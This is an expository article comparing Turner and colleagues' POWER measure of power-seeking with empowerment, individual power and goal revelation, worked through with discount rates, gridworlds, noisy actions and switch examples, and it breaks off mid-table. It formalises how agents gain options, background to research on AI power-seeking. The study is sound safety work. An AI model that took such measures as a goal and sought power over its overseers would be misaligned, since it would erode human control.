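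In another state in the paper, as in the kitchen, the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. On its first move, the robot can go to whichever of the two rooms has the higher reward and remain there, so the kitchen has a POWER of 2/3, again at every discount rate.

The remaining state falls between these two. To picture it, replace the study with a balcony where both buttons lead straight back to the kitchen. If the kitchen's reward k is at least as high as the balcony's reward b, the robot stays in the kitchen and its normalised value is k. If the balcony is better, the robot can only visit it every other step, alternating b, k, b, k and so on. The discounted share of time on the balcony is 1/(1 + γ) and the share in the kitchen is γ/(1 + γ), so its normalised value is (b + γk)/(1 + γ). Both cases fit a single expression, (max(k, b) + γk)/(1 + γ), and its average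 is

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

An impatient robot, with γ near 0, has POWER just under 2/3 because the next step's reward counts far more than later ones. As γ rises, the forced return trips matter more, and POWER falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58. Greater patience can therefore reduce POWER when the agent can't stay in the best place.

In the hall of the original house, going left gives the robot the cupboard's reward. Going right gives it the kitchen's reward for one step, then the better of the kitchen's and the study's. Averaging the value of the better route over uniform rewards gives the hall a POWER of 2/3 + γ(1 + γ)/24.

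| Starting room | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Kitchen next to a balcony | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Kitchen next to the study | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Hall of the original house | 0.667 | 0.698 | 0.738 | 0.750 |

An impatient robot in the hall chooses between two rooms, but a very patient one chooses among three because one step of delay hardly matters to it. The expected maximum of three draws is 3/4.

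POWER measures how well the agent would do if it were in a state, whether or not it has any reason to go there. The hall has the highest POWER in the house, even though no door leads into it and so no policy that starts in another room passes through it. *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, a summary written after conversations with Turner, correctly describes POWER as expected optimal value, but then glosses it as how "many" reward functions have an optimal policy that passes through the state. That gloss is closer to optimality probability, a separate quantity.

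### Upper and lower limits

At best, an agent collects the highest reward in the environment at every step, so POWER is at most the expected value of that reward. A state's POWER equals this limit if the agent can move from it to any state in one step with certainty and can stay in each state. With uniform rewards and four rooms, the limit is 4/5. The hall's POWER is below the limit even for a very patient robot, because the robot can't stay in the hall.

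The limit is loose in a large environment because the best of, say, a million uniform rewards is almost certain to be close to 1. Turner's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives a tighter limit for independent and identically distributed rewards. For each step t, it takes the expected maximum of as many reward draws as there are states the agent could occupy, then adds these maxima with weights (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹. From the hall, the robot could be in either of two rooms after one step and any of three rooms after two or more. At γ = 0.9 this gives a limit of 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 3/4, or about 0.742, compared with the hall's actual POWER of 0.738. The small gap comes from goals for which the best first room is not on the way to the best final room.

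For the same kind of reward distribution, Turner also proves that POWER is at least the average reward of a single state. If the distribution is continuous and γ is strictly between 0 and 1, a state has this minimum POWER only if the agent has no choice about its future. With uniform rewards the minimum is 0.5, so a POWER of 0.5 means that the agent has no options.

Delay lowers POWER towards this minimum. Suppose the robot must make five forced moves along a one-way corridor to reach the kitchen. At γ = 0.9, the POWER at the start of the corridor is a weighted average of the kitchen's POWER (0.67) and the average reward (1/2). The kitchen's POWER has a weight of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the average reward has the rest. The result is about 0.60, less than the kitchen's POWER, although the robot will have the same choices once it arrives.

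### Reversible and irreversible moves

Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction, with certainty and in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where b and c are now the lowest and highest possible rewards. This is because an agent in the worse state can use its first step to move to the better one. At worst, it receives the lowest reward for that step, which has a weight of only 1 − γ, and then has the same options as an agent that started in the better state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

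Turner's dissertation shows that in the limit γ = 1, all states have the same POWER if every state can reach every other state. A perfectly patient agent is no worse off starting in an awkward corner of a maze, because the time it takes to walk out doesn't matter. Differences in POWER at γ = 1 therefore come only from moves that the agent can't undo, such as entering the cupboard.

Less intuitively, no action can be expected to increase POWER at γ = 1. If an agent is sure that it can eventually reach some state, it already has at least as much POWER as it would have there. A penniless agent that is sure it can earn a fortune therefore has at least as much POWER as it will have once it is rich. In everyday speech, earning the fortune would count as gaining power. POWER can match this usage only when γ is below 1, because the years spent earning the money then reduce the value of having it.

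### Actions that seek POWER

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing actions. At a given state and discount rate, one action seeks more POWER than another if the average POWER of the states it may lead to is at least as high. In the hall, pressing right leads to the kitchen, whose POWER is 2/3, and pressing left leads to the cupboard, whose POWER is 1/2, so right seeks more POWER. If the right-hand door jams half the time, as before, the average for right falls to 7/12, still above left's 1/2.

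Whether an action counts as POWER-seeking depends on where it leads, not on why the agent takes it. A robot whose goal is to be in the kitchen takes the POWER-seeking action when it goes there, and so does a robot that presses buttons at random and happens to end up there. Which state has more POWER also depends on the reward distribution. If the distribution rewards only the cupboard, the cupboard has the maximum POWER.

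The discount rate can reverse the comparison too. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go up, go down or stay. When γ is close to 0, going down seeks the most POWER, because the state below offers the most immediate successors. When γ is close to 1, staying seeks the most POWER, and going up seeks more than going down. Two observers who agree about the environment and the possible goals could therefore still disagree about which action seeks power if they have different time spans in mind.

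Turner also cautions against classifying whole policies as POWER-seeking or not, because the same policy can take the most POWER-seeking action in one state and the least POWER-seeking action in the next. He compares this to a consumer who earns money to spend it.

### Agents that are not optimal

The definition so far assumes that the agent acts optimally, which is why even an ordinary lottery player has high POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore replace the optimal policy with one returned by a function called pol, which takes a reward function and a discount rate as inputs. They informally describe the returned policy as the best one the agent knows about. Suboptimal POWER is the average normalised value that the agent obtains by following these policies. If pol always returns an optimal policy, suboptimal POWER equals ordinary POWER.

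Their example has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. From the starting state, half the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. On the left, half the actions lead to terminal state 1 and the other half to terminal state 2. On the right, one action leads to terminal state 3, another leads to terminal state 4, and the rest lead to terminal state 5. An agent that explores at random will soon discover states 1, 2 and 5, but it has practically no chance of finding states 3 and 4.

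The example sets γ to 1, so only the terminal state the agent reaches matters. Rewards are independent and identically distributed, and the last column of the table is for the case where they are uniform.

| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | Uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | Mean of one draw | 1/2 |
| How to reach states 1, 2 and 5 | Expected maximum of 3 draws | 3/4 |
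| How to reach all five terminal states | Expected maximum of 5 draws | 5/6 |

The random agent may end up in several different places, but it gets only the mean because its behaviour doesn't depend on the goal. The environment is the same in all three rows, so the agent gains power only by learning.

An agent's knowledge also affects which state has more power. The agent in the second row can choose between two terminal states on the left, for a value of 2/3, but can only reach state 5 on the right, for a value of 1/2, so the left-hand state has more power for this agent. Ordinary POWER ranks the right-hand state higher because an optimal agent can reach three terminal states there, for a value of 3/4. Applying ordinary POWER to a limited agent may therefore rank two states in the wrong order, not just overestimate the power of both.

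Ordinary POWER requires a model of the environment, a reward distribution and a discount rate. Suboptimal POWER also requires an account of what the agent would do for every goal in the distribution, including goals it has never had. The lower limit on ordinary POWER also no longer holds. An agent that always chose the worse of two terminal states would get the expected minimum of two draws, 1/3, which is less than it would get with no choice.

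### Calculating POWER by sampling

An exact calculation divides the space of reward functions into regions according to which visit distribution is best, and integrates the value over each region. The balcony example needed only two regions, one where the kitchen has the higher reward and one where the balcony does. Turner notes that, in general, both the regions and the integrals can be difficult to compute. A maze with 100 cells and five actions, for example, has 5¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, although many produce the same visit distribution.

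POWER is easier to calculate when the agent's options fall into groups whose rewards are independent. For example, the two routes out of the hall share no rooms, so the probability that both are worth at most v is the product of the probabilities for each route. Turner uses this rule to calculate POWER step by step in tree-like environments.

In most other cases, sampling is simpler.

1. Draw a reward function from D.
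2. Find the optimal value of every state for that reward function.
3. Subtract each state's own reward and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ.
4. Repeat with new reward functions and average the results.

The usual method for the second step is value iteration. It starts with a guess for the value of each state, then repeatedly replaces each value with the state's reward plus γ times the best expected value of the next state. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its initial size takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99, so the calculation takes longer for agents that give more weight to future rewards.

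Turner also gives a limit on the sampling error. If rewards lie between b and c, the probability that an estimate from n reward functions is wrong by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2nε² / (c − b)²).

For rewards between 0 and 1, about 18,500 samples are enough to estimate a state's POWER to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the size of the environment. That may be too few to compare neighbouring states, since their POWER may differ by less than 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Using the same sampled goals for both states helps, because much of the random error then cancels.

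### Maps of POWER in a maze

Gridworlds, in which an agent moves between the cells of a grid, are small enough for this method. Suppose the agent can stay in its cell or move to any open neighbouring cell, and each cell's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. When γ is close to 0, POWER is the expected maximum reward among the cells the agent can occupy next. On an open 3 × 3 grid, the agent can occupy three cells next from a corner, four from the middle of an edge and five from the centre, so POWER is 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 respectively.

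In a maze, the same rule gives 2/3 for a dead end, 3/4 for a corridor and 4/5 for a junction of three corridors. At γ = 0.01, a map of POWER follows this pattern closely. All junctions have roughly the same POWER, wherever they are, and so do all dead ends.

At γ = 0.99, the highest POWER values shift to a few cells that are central to the whole maze. Two junctions can have the same number of exits while one is at least ten steps from the far corner and the other is at most seven steps from any cell. The short-sighted agent has almost equal POWER at both, but the far-sighted agent has more at the second because it may need to travel to a reward anywhere in the maze. The same shift from local junctions to central cells appears on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

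The colours on such maps can mislead because they run from the lowest to the highest value at each discount rate. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells differ by at most 0.01, and the differences across the whole maze disappear as γ approaches 1. The far-sighted agent's POWER is concentrated in that few cells rank near the top, but those cells may have only slightly more POWER than the rest.

### The cost in large systems

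Value iteration runs in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, so at any fixed γ below 1, sampling can approximate POWER efficiently in this technical sense. But a system with 30 on-off switches has more than a billion states, and each extra switch doubles the number. Value iteration has to update every state in every round, for every sampled goal, and it requires the transition probabilities.

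For systems of that size, engineers train a policy instead of solving for the optimal one. To estimate POWER in the same way, they would have to train a policy for each of thousands of sampled goals, or train a single system that can pursue any goal. Either way, they would be estimating suboptimal POWER, with the training method as part of pol. A low estimate for a state could then mean that the state offers few options or that training failed to find them.

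## When do the two measures agree?

The measures agree most clearly when there is no noise or delay. Suppose an agent can move with certainty to any of k final states in one step, and then has to stay there. Later actions change nothing, so empowerment is log₂ k over any number of steps. The discount rate doesn't affect POWER, because the agent collects the same reward at every step after the move. With independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, POWER is k/(k + 1), the expected maximum of k draws.

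| Final states within reach | Empowerment in bits | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.89 |

Both columns rise with k, so the measures always rank two such states in the same order. In the four-room house, a very patient robot can reach one room where it can stay from the cupboard, two from the kitchen and three from the hall. Both POWER and two-step empowerment rank the hall highest, then the kitchen, then the cupboard.

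However, each doubling of k adds one bit of empowerment, while the gains in POWER shrink because POWER can't exceed the highest possible reward. In this case, POWER = 1/(1 + 2^(−𝔈)), where 𝔈 is empowerment.

The difference in scale matters when an action has an uncertain result. Suppose a safe door leads to a state from which the agent can reach four final states, while a risky door leads with equal probability to a state from which it can reach one or a state from which it can reach 32. The average empowerment is 2 bits behind the safe door and 2.5 bits behind the risky one, but the average POWER is 0.80 behind the safe door and 0.73 behind the risky one. The two measures therefore rank the doors differently, even though they rank the three states in the same order.

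### The reward distribution sets the scale

If rewards are independent and identically distributed and vary at all, each extra draw raises the expected maximum. The ranking by k is therefore the same for all such distributions, not just the uniform one, but the gaps between values can differ a great deal.

Suppose each final state is worth 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. POWER is then 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which gives 0.010, 0.020, 0.039 and 0.077 for one, two, four and eight final states. It is almost proportional to the number of options, because the agent needs many of them to have much chance of finding one worth 1. The risky door now has the higher average POWER, 0.14 against 0.039.

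With the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extremes such as the highest flood of the year, POWER is an exact rescaling of empowerment. The probability that one Gumbel draw is at most x is exp(−e^(−x/β)), where β sets the spread. The probability that k independent draws are all at most x is this expression to the power k:

exp(−k·e^(−x/β)) = exp(−e^(−(x − β ln k)/β)).

This is the original distribution shifted upwards by β ln k. The mean of one draw is about 0.577β, so

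POWER = 0.577β + β ln k = 0.577β + 0.693β × 𝔈.

If β is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, each extra bit of empowerment adds exactly one unit of POWER. The averages then also agree, and the risky door scores higher on both measures.

This case falls outside Turner and colleagues' definition because Gumbel rewards are unbounded, but the formula still works because the average exists. No bounded distribution could match empowerment for every k, because log₂ k grows without limit and POWER can't when rewards are bounded. A Gumbel distribution with its extreme values cut off would come close until k became very large.

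Economists have two similar ways to value a menu of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) studied how to rank menus by the freedom of choice they offer, and showed that counting the options is the only method that satisfies three simple axioms. Empowerment in a deterministic world resembles this count. Kreps (1979) valued a menu by the value of its best option, averaged over the tastes the chooser might turn out to have, and POWER resembles this average.

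For Kreps, a second bottle of the same wine adds nothing to the menu, because no taste would make it better than the first. Assuming independent rewards rules out such duplicates, because each state gets its own reward draw however similar it is to another, and this makes POWER behave like a count.

### A lower bound with noise

When actions have uncertain results, the agent chooses among probability distributions over outcomes, and there may be no obvious way to count its options. Salge and colleagues hypothesised that maximising empowerment would still produce behaviour that helps with a range of goals. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) proved a limited version of this hypothesis in *The Geometry of Empowerment*.

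One version of empowerment replaces the fixed number of steps with a random stopping time, whose distribution depends on the discount rate γ. The probability of stopping in a state is then that state's count in the visit distribution, multiplied by 1 − γ. The agent chooses among "skills", which are policies that can react to what happens along the way. Empowerment is the most information that the choice of skill can carry about the state where the process stops.

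Ji and colleagues then draw an independent reward for each state from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a variance equal to the number of states. The agent sees the rewards and picks the skill with the highest expected reward at the stopping time. They prove that, on average, this reward is at least about half the information that the skills carry, measured in units of 1.44 bits. An optimal agent can choose from all policies, so its POWER under these rewards is at least as high. (Gaussian rewards are unbounded, so this again stretches the definition.)

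High empowerment therefore guarantees some POWER under this reward distribution, but Ji and colleagues stress that the two measures may still rank states differently. In their counterexample, the agent can reliably reach two outcomes from one state and can reach three, less reliably, from another.

The same reversal occurs with uniform rewards. Suppose that in the three-outcome state, each action reaches its target 85 per cent of the time and otherwise leads to one of the other two outcomes at random. This state's empowerment is 0.83 bits, less than the 1 bit of a state with two certain outcomes, but its POWER is 0.69, more than the other state's 0.67. Misses remove much of the information that the outcome gives about the agent's action, but the agent still collects the reward for whichever outcome it reaches.

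### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that is closer to both. They wanted an objective for AI systems that help people keep their power, and they argue that empowerment lacks a clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Their measure, individual power, starts from a family of possible goals, each of which is a set of states that the person might want the world to be in. For each goal g, they estimate C(g), the probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Individual power is

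I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all goals in the family.

The exponent ζ controls how much reliability counts. A person who can attain either of two goals for certain has an individual power of 1 bit for any ζ. A person with a 50 per cent chance at each of four goals also has 1 bit when ζ = 1, but has zero when ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favour. The logarithm comes from an axiom about unrelated situations. Someone who can attain any of three goals in one situation and any of four in another can attain twelve combinations, and the logarithm makes the power over those combinations equal the sum of the powers in the two situations.

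Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of individual power, which matches empowerment in the simplest case. Individual power is a relative of POWER, too, but it isn't the same quantity. The relation is clearest for goals of the form "reach this state". Take N final states and N equally likely reward functions, each of which gives a reward of 1 to one final state and nothing to any other state. For each such goal, an optimal agent's contribution to POWER is its best chance of reaching that state. With ζ = 1 and no discounting, these chances add up to N times POWER, so

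I = log₂(N × POWER).

An agent that can reach four of 16 final states has a POWER of 0.25 and an individual power of 2 bits. If the modeller adds 16 more goals that the agent can't attain, POWER halves to 0.125, but individual power stays at 2 bits.

Outside this special case, the two quantities differ more. POWER allows any pattern of rewards across states, while individual power uses goals that a person either attains or doesn't. Individual power also depends on a model of how the person would actually behave, including their mistakes, so it is closer to suboptimal POWER.

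Heitzig and Potham compare individual power with empowerment in a single-step world where each outcome is a goal. They prove that if the agent is fully rational and ζ = 1, individual power is at least as high as empowerment. For the robot with two buttons that each work 90 per cent of the time, individual power is log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits, and empowerment is 0.53 bits. The inequality can fail for an agent that makes mistakes, since mistakes reduce individual power but not empowerment.

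### From attaining goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a bound in the other direction, showing how much empowerment a given level of individual power guarantees. The proof goes through a quantity they call goal revelation, which is the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of states that results from pursuing it. It measures how much an observer would learn about the goal by watching what happens. If all N goals are equally likely beforehand, goal revelation can't exceed log₂ N bits. The result is a chain:

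attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

The attainment floor is a number calculated from individual power, and empowerment here is the closed-loop version that covers the whole trajectory.

To derive the lower bound, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that no trajectory satisfies two goals and that no goal is met at the start. They imagine an observer who guesses that the person wanted whichever goal the person attained. This guess is right whenever the person succeeds, so its chance of being right is at least the average chance of success, which is at least 2ᴵ/N. Discounting and an exponent above 1 only lower this figure, so the argument still holds.

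A standard result called Fano's inequality then limits how uncertain the observer can be. If the guess is wrong with probability e, the remaining uncertainty about the goal is at most

h(e) + e log₂(N − 1),

where h is the binary entropy. The first term covers whether the guess is right, and the second covers which of the other N − 1 goals is the true one when it is wrong. Subtracting this from log₂ N gives the floor. With four goals and a 90 per cent chance of attaining each, individual power is 1.85 bits and the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.63 bits, so the floor is 1.37 bits. If the guarantee on the guess is no better than chance, the floor is zero.

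The next inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the trajectory can't contain more information about the goal than the actions transmit. Massey proved this bound for channels with feedback. Directed information exceeds goal revelation when the person's actions vary in ways the goal doesn't explain, for example through random exploration. If each goal leads to a deterministic policy, the two are equal.

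The final inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over ways of choosing actions, and a person's behaviour, averaged over the goals they might have, is one of those ways.

In the simplest case, with k final states as the goals, every quantity in the chain equals log₂ k. The quantities are also equal for the robot with two noisy buttons, where the attainment floor and empowerment are both 0.53 bits. In a single-step world where a rational agent's goals are the outcomes and ζ = 1, the chain and Heitzig and Potham's result together show that empowerment lies between the attainment floor and individual power. If an agent in such a world can reach each of four goals with a 90 per cent chance, its empowerment is between 1.37 and 1.85 bits.

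Without those conditions, empowerment can be high while individual power is low, for instance if the person controls many switches that don't affect any goal. Goal revelation has a similar weakness. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two goals, each of which the person attains 90 per cent of the time. If someone swaps the connections and the person keeps pressing the same buttons as before, the outcomes still reveal 0.9 bits about the goal, but the person never attains it. Ordinary POWER would not fall, because an optimal agent would press the other button.

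The attainment floor also doesn't apply to overlapping goals, such as wanting to be in the kitchen and wanting to be somewhere warm. For these, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a separate floor, based on how often people satisfy the goal they are pursuing compared with how often they would satisfy a goal by chance. If there are ten goals, an average trajectory satisfies two of them, and people satisfy their own goal 90 per cent of the time, then goal revelation, and therefore empowerment, is at least 1.65 bits.

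### Agreement in random environments

Bounds do not determine how often the two measures rank states in the same order. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested this on 50,000 random single-step states, in 1,000 environments of 50 states each. Each state had eight actions and five possible outcomes, with outcome probabilities drawn at random for each action. Every outcome was a goal, and for each goal the simulated person chose the action most likely to attain it.

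The predicted order held in all 50,000 states. The average attainment floor was 0.27 bits, goal revelation 0.50 bits and empowerment 0.59 bits, while individual power averaged 1.23 bits. The rankings agreed less well:

| Measures compared | Mean rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% of environments |
| Goal revelation and attainment floor | 0.62 | 41.8% of environments |
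| Empowerment and attainment floor | 0.58 | Not reported |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which compares how two measures order every pair of states. A value of 0.58 means that empowerment and the attainment floor put about 79 per cent of pairs in the same order. The figures for the best state are also far above the 2 per cent expected by chance with 50 states. When two measures had different best states, the best state on one often still ranked high on the other. The state with the highest attainment floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

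The last row in effect also compares empowerment with a form of POWER. With this simulation's settings, the attainment floor rises whenever individual power rises, and individual power is log₂(N × POWER) for the goals "reach this outcome". The attainment floor, individual power and this form of POWER therefore rank the states identically. The correlation of 0.58 applies to that reward distribution and might differ for uniform rewards.

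The states were also very noisy, with an average empowerment of 0.59 bits out of a possible 2.32. When Ruiz-Serra and colleagues made each action's results more predictable, the correlation of goal revelation with empowerment rose to 0.81, and its correlation with the attainment floor rose to 0.72. With eight outcomes and 12 actions at the original noise setting, these correlations fell to 0.70 and 0.56. In other respects the test made agreement more likely, since every outcome mattered to some goal and the person always knew which action was best.

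## When do they disagree, and which verdict is right?

In the random environments that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested, empowerment and one form of POWER ranked about one in five pairs of states in opposite orders. The states differed only in how their actions spread probability over five outcomes. In richer environments, the measures can also rank states differently when the states differ in the timing of choices, in the agent's control over things that no goal depends on, or in how much is at stake.

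### Time

Calculating empowerment requires choosing a number of steps, n, and Turner and colleagues object that this choice is arbitrary. They describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even. A landing between two bedrooms has this property if both buttons in either bedroom lead back to the landing. A robot that starts on the landing can be in either bedroom after an odd number of presses, but it must be on the landing after an even number. Its empowerment is therefore 1 bit when n is odd and 0 when n is even, so it never converges as n grows. For a robot that starts in a bedroom, the values are swapped, so each extra step reverses the ranking of the landing and the bedroom.

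POWER does not have this problem. With independent uniform rewards, the POWER of all three rooms approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1. At lower values of γ, the landing has slightly more POWER than the bedrooms because the robot can reach its preferred bedroom one step sooner from there.

Because empowerment is measured over a fixed number of steps, a small change in the environment can also make it change abruptly. Suppose a corridor of five forced moves leads to a lobby with eight final rooms. At the start of the corridor, six-step empowerment is 3 bits. Adding one move to the corridor reduces it to 0, while POWER at γ = 0.9 only falls from 0.73 to 0.71. Turner is referring to this kind of behaviour when he calls empowerment "discontinuously sensitive" to the horizon.

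Turner and colleagues' other example is harder to dismiss, because its two states have equal empowerment at every n, although one gives the agent more control than the other. Two small museums show how this can happen. In both, the robot goes from the entrance into an east or west gallery, and then into a red or blue room, where it stays. In the linked museum, the east gallery leads only to the red room and the west gallery only to the blue one. In the open museum, each gallery leads to both rooms.

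In both museums, the robot can be in either of two places after one or more presses, so empowerment is always 1 bit. But if a goal gives a reward of 1 each for the east gallery and the blue room, the robot can collect both rewards in the open museum and only one in the linked museum.

| | Linked museum | Open museum |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, any n | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Trajectory empowerment, two or more steps | 1 bit | 2 bits |
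| POWER at γ = 0.5 | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| POWER at γ = 0.9 | 0.651 | 0.667 |
| POWER at γ near 0 or 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

POWER differs because the linked museum bundles each gallery with a room. The robot must choose between two such pairs, and a good gallery often comes with a mediocre room, so the better pair is worth less than the better gallery followed by the better room. At the two extremes of γ, only the gallery or only the room counts, so bundling doesn't lower POWER.

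In an earlier version of the paper, Turner and colleagues considered adding up empowerment over all n, discounting later steps. This sum gives the landing a definite score, but it can't distinguish between two museums whose empowerment is equal at every step. The random stopping time that Ji and colleagues use brings in a discount rate but fails for a similar reason. The robot still stops in only one place, so the score never reflects the gallery and the room together.

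Trajectory empowerment distinguishes the museums, because the linked one allows two histories and the open one allows four. It also removes the alternation on the landing, where the total now grows by an average of half a bit per step. Turner and colleagues concede in the published version that a channel capacity over whole trajectories might handle their cases. They still consider POWER better suited to MDPs because its definition uses optimal value. That is a reason to prefer POWER, but it isn't a counterexample to trajectory empowerment.

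The trajectory form also addresses a related objection, that counting reachable states ignores how long the agent can stay in them. The kitchen has 1 bit of endpoint empowerment at every n, whether it is next to the study or next to the balcony, which sends the robot straight back. Over two presses, the trajectory form gives 2 bits with the study and 1.58 with the balcony, so it ranks the study higher, as POWER does.

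Unlike POWER and two-step endpoint empowerment, the trajectory form ranks the kitchen above the hall, because a robot in the kitchen can start moving back and forth between the kitchen and the study one step earlier than one in the hall. Over ten presses from the kitchen, it can produce 1,024 different histories. But for any reward function on the rooms, the robot needs at most two plans: stay in the kitchen, or move to the study and stay there.

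The other histories would matter to an agent that wanted to be in the study on the fourth, fifth and ninth steps. A reward function on rooms can't express that goal unless the state also includes a clock. So the objection to endpoint empowerment still holds, but it doesn't apply to empowerment in general. The two measures still differ in which parts of the future they count. Trajectory empowerment counts every distinguishable history equally, while POWER counts a difference between histories only if it affects how well the agent does at some goal, and gives later differences less weight.

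### Noise

Noise alone can reverse a ranking, as with the two certain outcomes that empowerment prefers and the three uncertain ones that POWER prefers. An action in the uncertain state hits its target with probability 0.85 and each of the other two outcomes with probability 0.075, so empowerment there is

log₂ 3 − H(0.85, 0.075, 0.075) = 1.585 − 0.760 ≈ 0.83 bits,

against 1 bit for two certain outcomes. For POWER with independent uniform rewards, the agent aims at the best of three outcomes. The expected values of the best, middle and worst of three draws are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so

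POWER = 0.85 × 3/4 + 0.075 × 1/2 + 0.075 × 1/4 ≈ 0.694,

against 0.667 for two certain outcomes.

The noise is equivalent to giving the agent the outcome it aimed at in 77.5 per cent of cases and a random one of the three outcomes in the other 22.5 per cent. The best of three draws is worth 0.25 more than a random draw, and the noise removes 22.5 per cent of that advantage, compared with 48 per cent of the empowerment.

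Empowerment falls faster because noise makes every outcome less informative, even the ones the agent intended, whereas only the misses reduce POWER. The contrast is clearest at small error rates. If two buttons each fail 1 per cent of the time, empowerment falls by 8 per cent but the advantage in POWER falls by only 2 per cent.

With uniform rewards, POWER ranks the three uncertain outcomes higher once each action succeeds more than about 78 per cent of the time. Empowerment does so only above about 90 per cent. The measures therefore disagree only when the success rate is between those two figures.

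POWER's threshold depends on the reward distribution. Suppose each outcome is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. POWER is then 0.990 for two certain outcomes and 0.977 for three uncertain ones, so it ranks the two certain outcomes higher, as empowerment does. A third outcome is rarely needed because one of the first two is nearly always worth 1, while a miss can still land the agent on an outcome worth 0.

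Each ranking is therefore correct for a particular use of the outcomes. If the agent wants to send messages by bringing about one outcome or another, two certain outcomes are better, because over many repetitions they carry an average of 1 bit per use, compared with 0.83 for three uncertain ones. If it wants the best available outcome and its tastes are as varied as the uniform distribution assumes, the three uncertain outcomes are better.

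### Control that serves no goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built an example in which empowerment ranks a useless set of controls above a useful one. A person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and a board of seven on-off switches. The person wants to reach one of the rooms, and a robot assistant can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

With the switches working, the person can flip any one of the seven or do nothing at each step. These eight distinguishable moves give 8³ = 512 histories over three steps, or 9 bits of trajectory empowerment. With the doors working, the person can enter one of four rooms at step one, two or three, or never enter any, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches, even though the person could attain any of the four goals with the doors and none with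 the switches.

This result holds more generally. For N rooms, m switches and T steps, the comparison is between T log₂(m + 1) bits for the switches and log₂(NT + 1) bits for the rooms. The first quantity is larger whenever there are more switches than rooms, and the gap grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues expect the same imbalance in most rich environments, since people care whether a room is clean but not where each dust particle lies.

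POWER leads to the same mistake when rewards are independent and identically distributed over all states, even though its definition refers to goals. A state consists of the person's location and the positions of all seven switches, so every arrangement of the switches gets its own reward draw. With the switches working, the person can reach eight arrangements in one step, including the present one, and can stay in any of them. Under uniform rewards, POWER is therefore at least 8/9 at every discount rate, and it approaches 128/129 for a very patient person, who can reach all 128 arrangements. With the doors working, the person can choose only among the hub and the four rooms, so POWER is 5/6.

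The mistake disappears if the reward distribution covers only the person's four possible goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for being in a particular room. Empowerment also ranks the doors higher when calculated with a sensor that reports only the person's location.

| Measure | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory empowerment, all states distinguishable | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
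| POWER, independent uniform rewards for all states | at least 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Trajectory empowerment, location sensor only | 0 bits | 3.70 bits |
| POWER, rewards only for the four rooms | 0 | 1 |

Empowerment researchers have for some time used sensors to focus empowerment on particular aspects of the world. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes deliberately leaving out parts of the sensor input for this purpose. Salge and colleagues likewise suggest a location sensor for an agent that should concentrate on changing its location.

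Leaving out the switches is a good reply to the example, but it requires knowledge of the task, and empowerment was attractive partly because it was designed to need none. The original definition counts whatever the agent can sense, so it would include the switches, which the person can see. POWER requires the same knowledge, supplied as a reward distribution that ignores the switches.

### Stakes

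A sensor can register two outcomes as the same or different, but it can't give one difference more weight than another. Amodei, Olah and colleagues ran into this limit in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) when they looked for ways to stop an agent from causing damage as a side effect of its task. One idea was to penalise empowerment so that the agent would avoid positions where it could easily do harm. A cleaning robot, for example, would have a reason not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics.

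They concluded that the idea would not work as it stood, because empowerment measures the precision of an agent's control more than its total impact. If an agent can press or not press a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes, the button adds only one bit. Conversely, an agent has maximum empowerment if somebody nearby writes down everything it does, even if nothing else comes of it. (Under the original definition, the notes count only if the agent can sense them.)

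When each outcome's reward is drawn independently, POWER doesn't distinguish a button that controls a city's electricity from one that switches a lamp from red to green. In both cases the agent chooses between two final states, so its POWER is 2/3 under uniform rewards. Comparing the agent that controls the electricity with one that has no button, in a city where the electricity always stays on, shows that other reward distributions give quite different results.

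| Reward distribution | POWER with the button | POWER without it |
|---|---|---|
| One uniform draw for each outcome | 0.667 | 0.500 |
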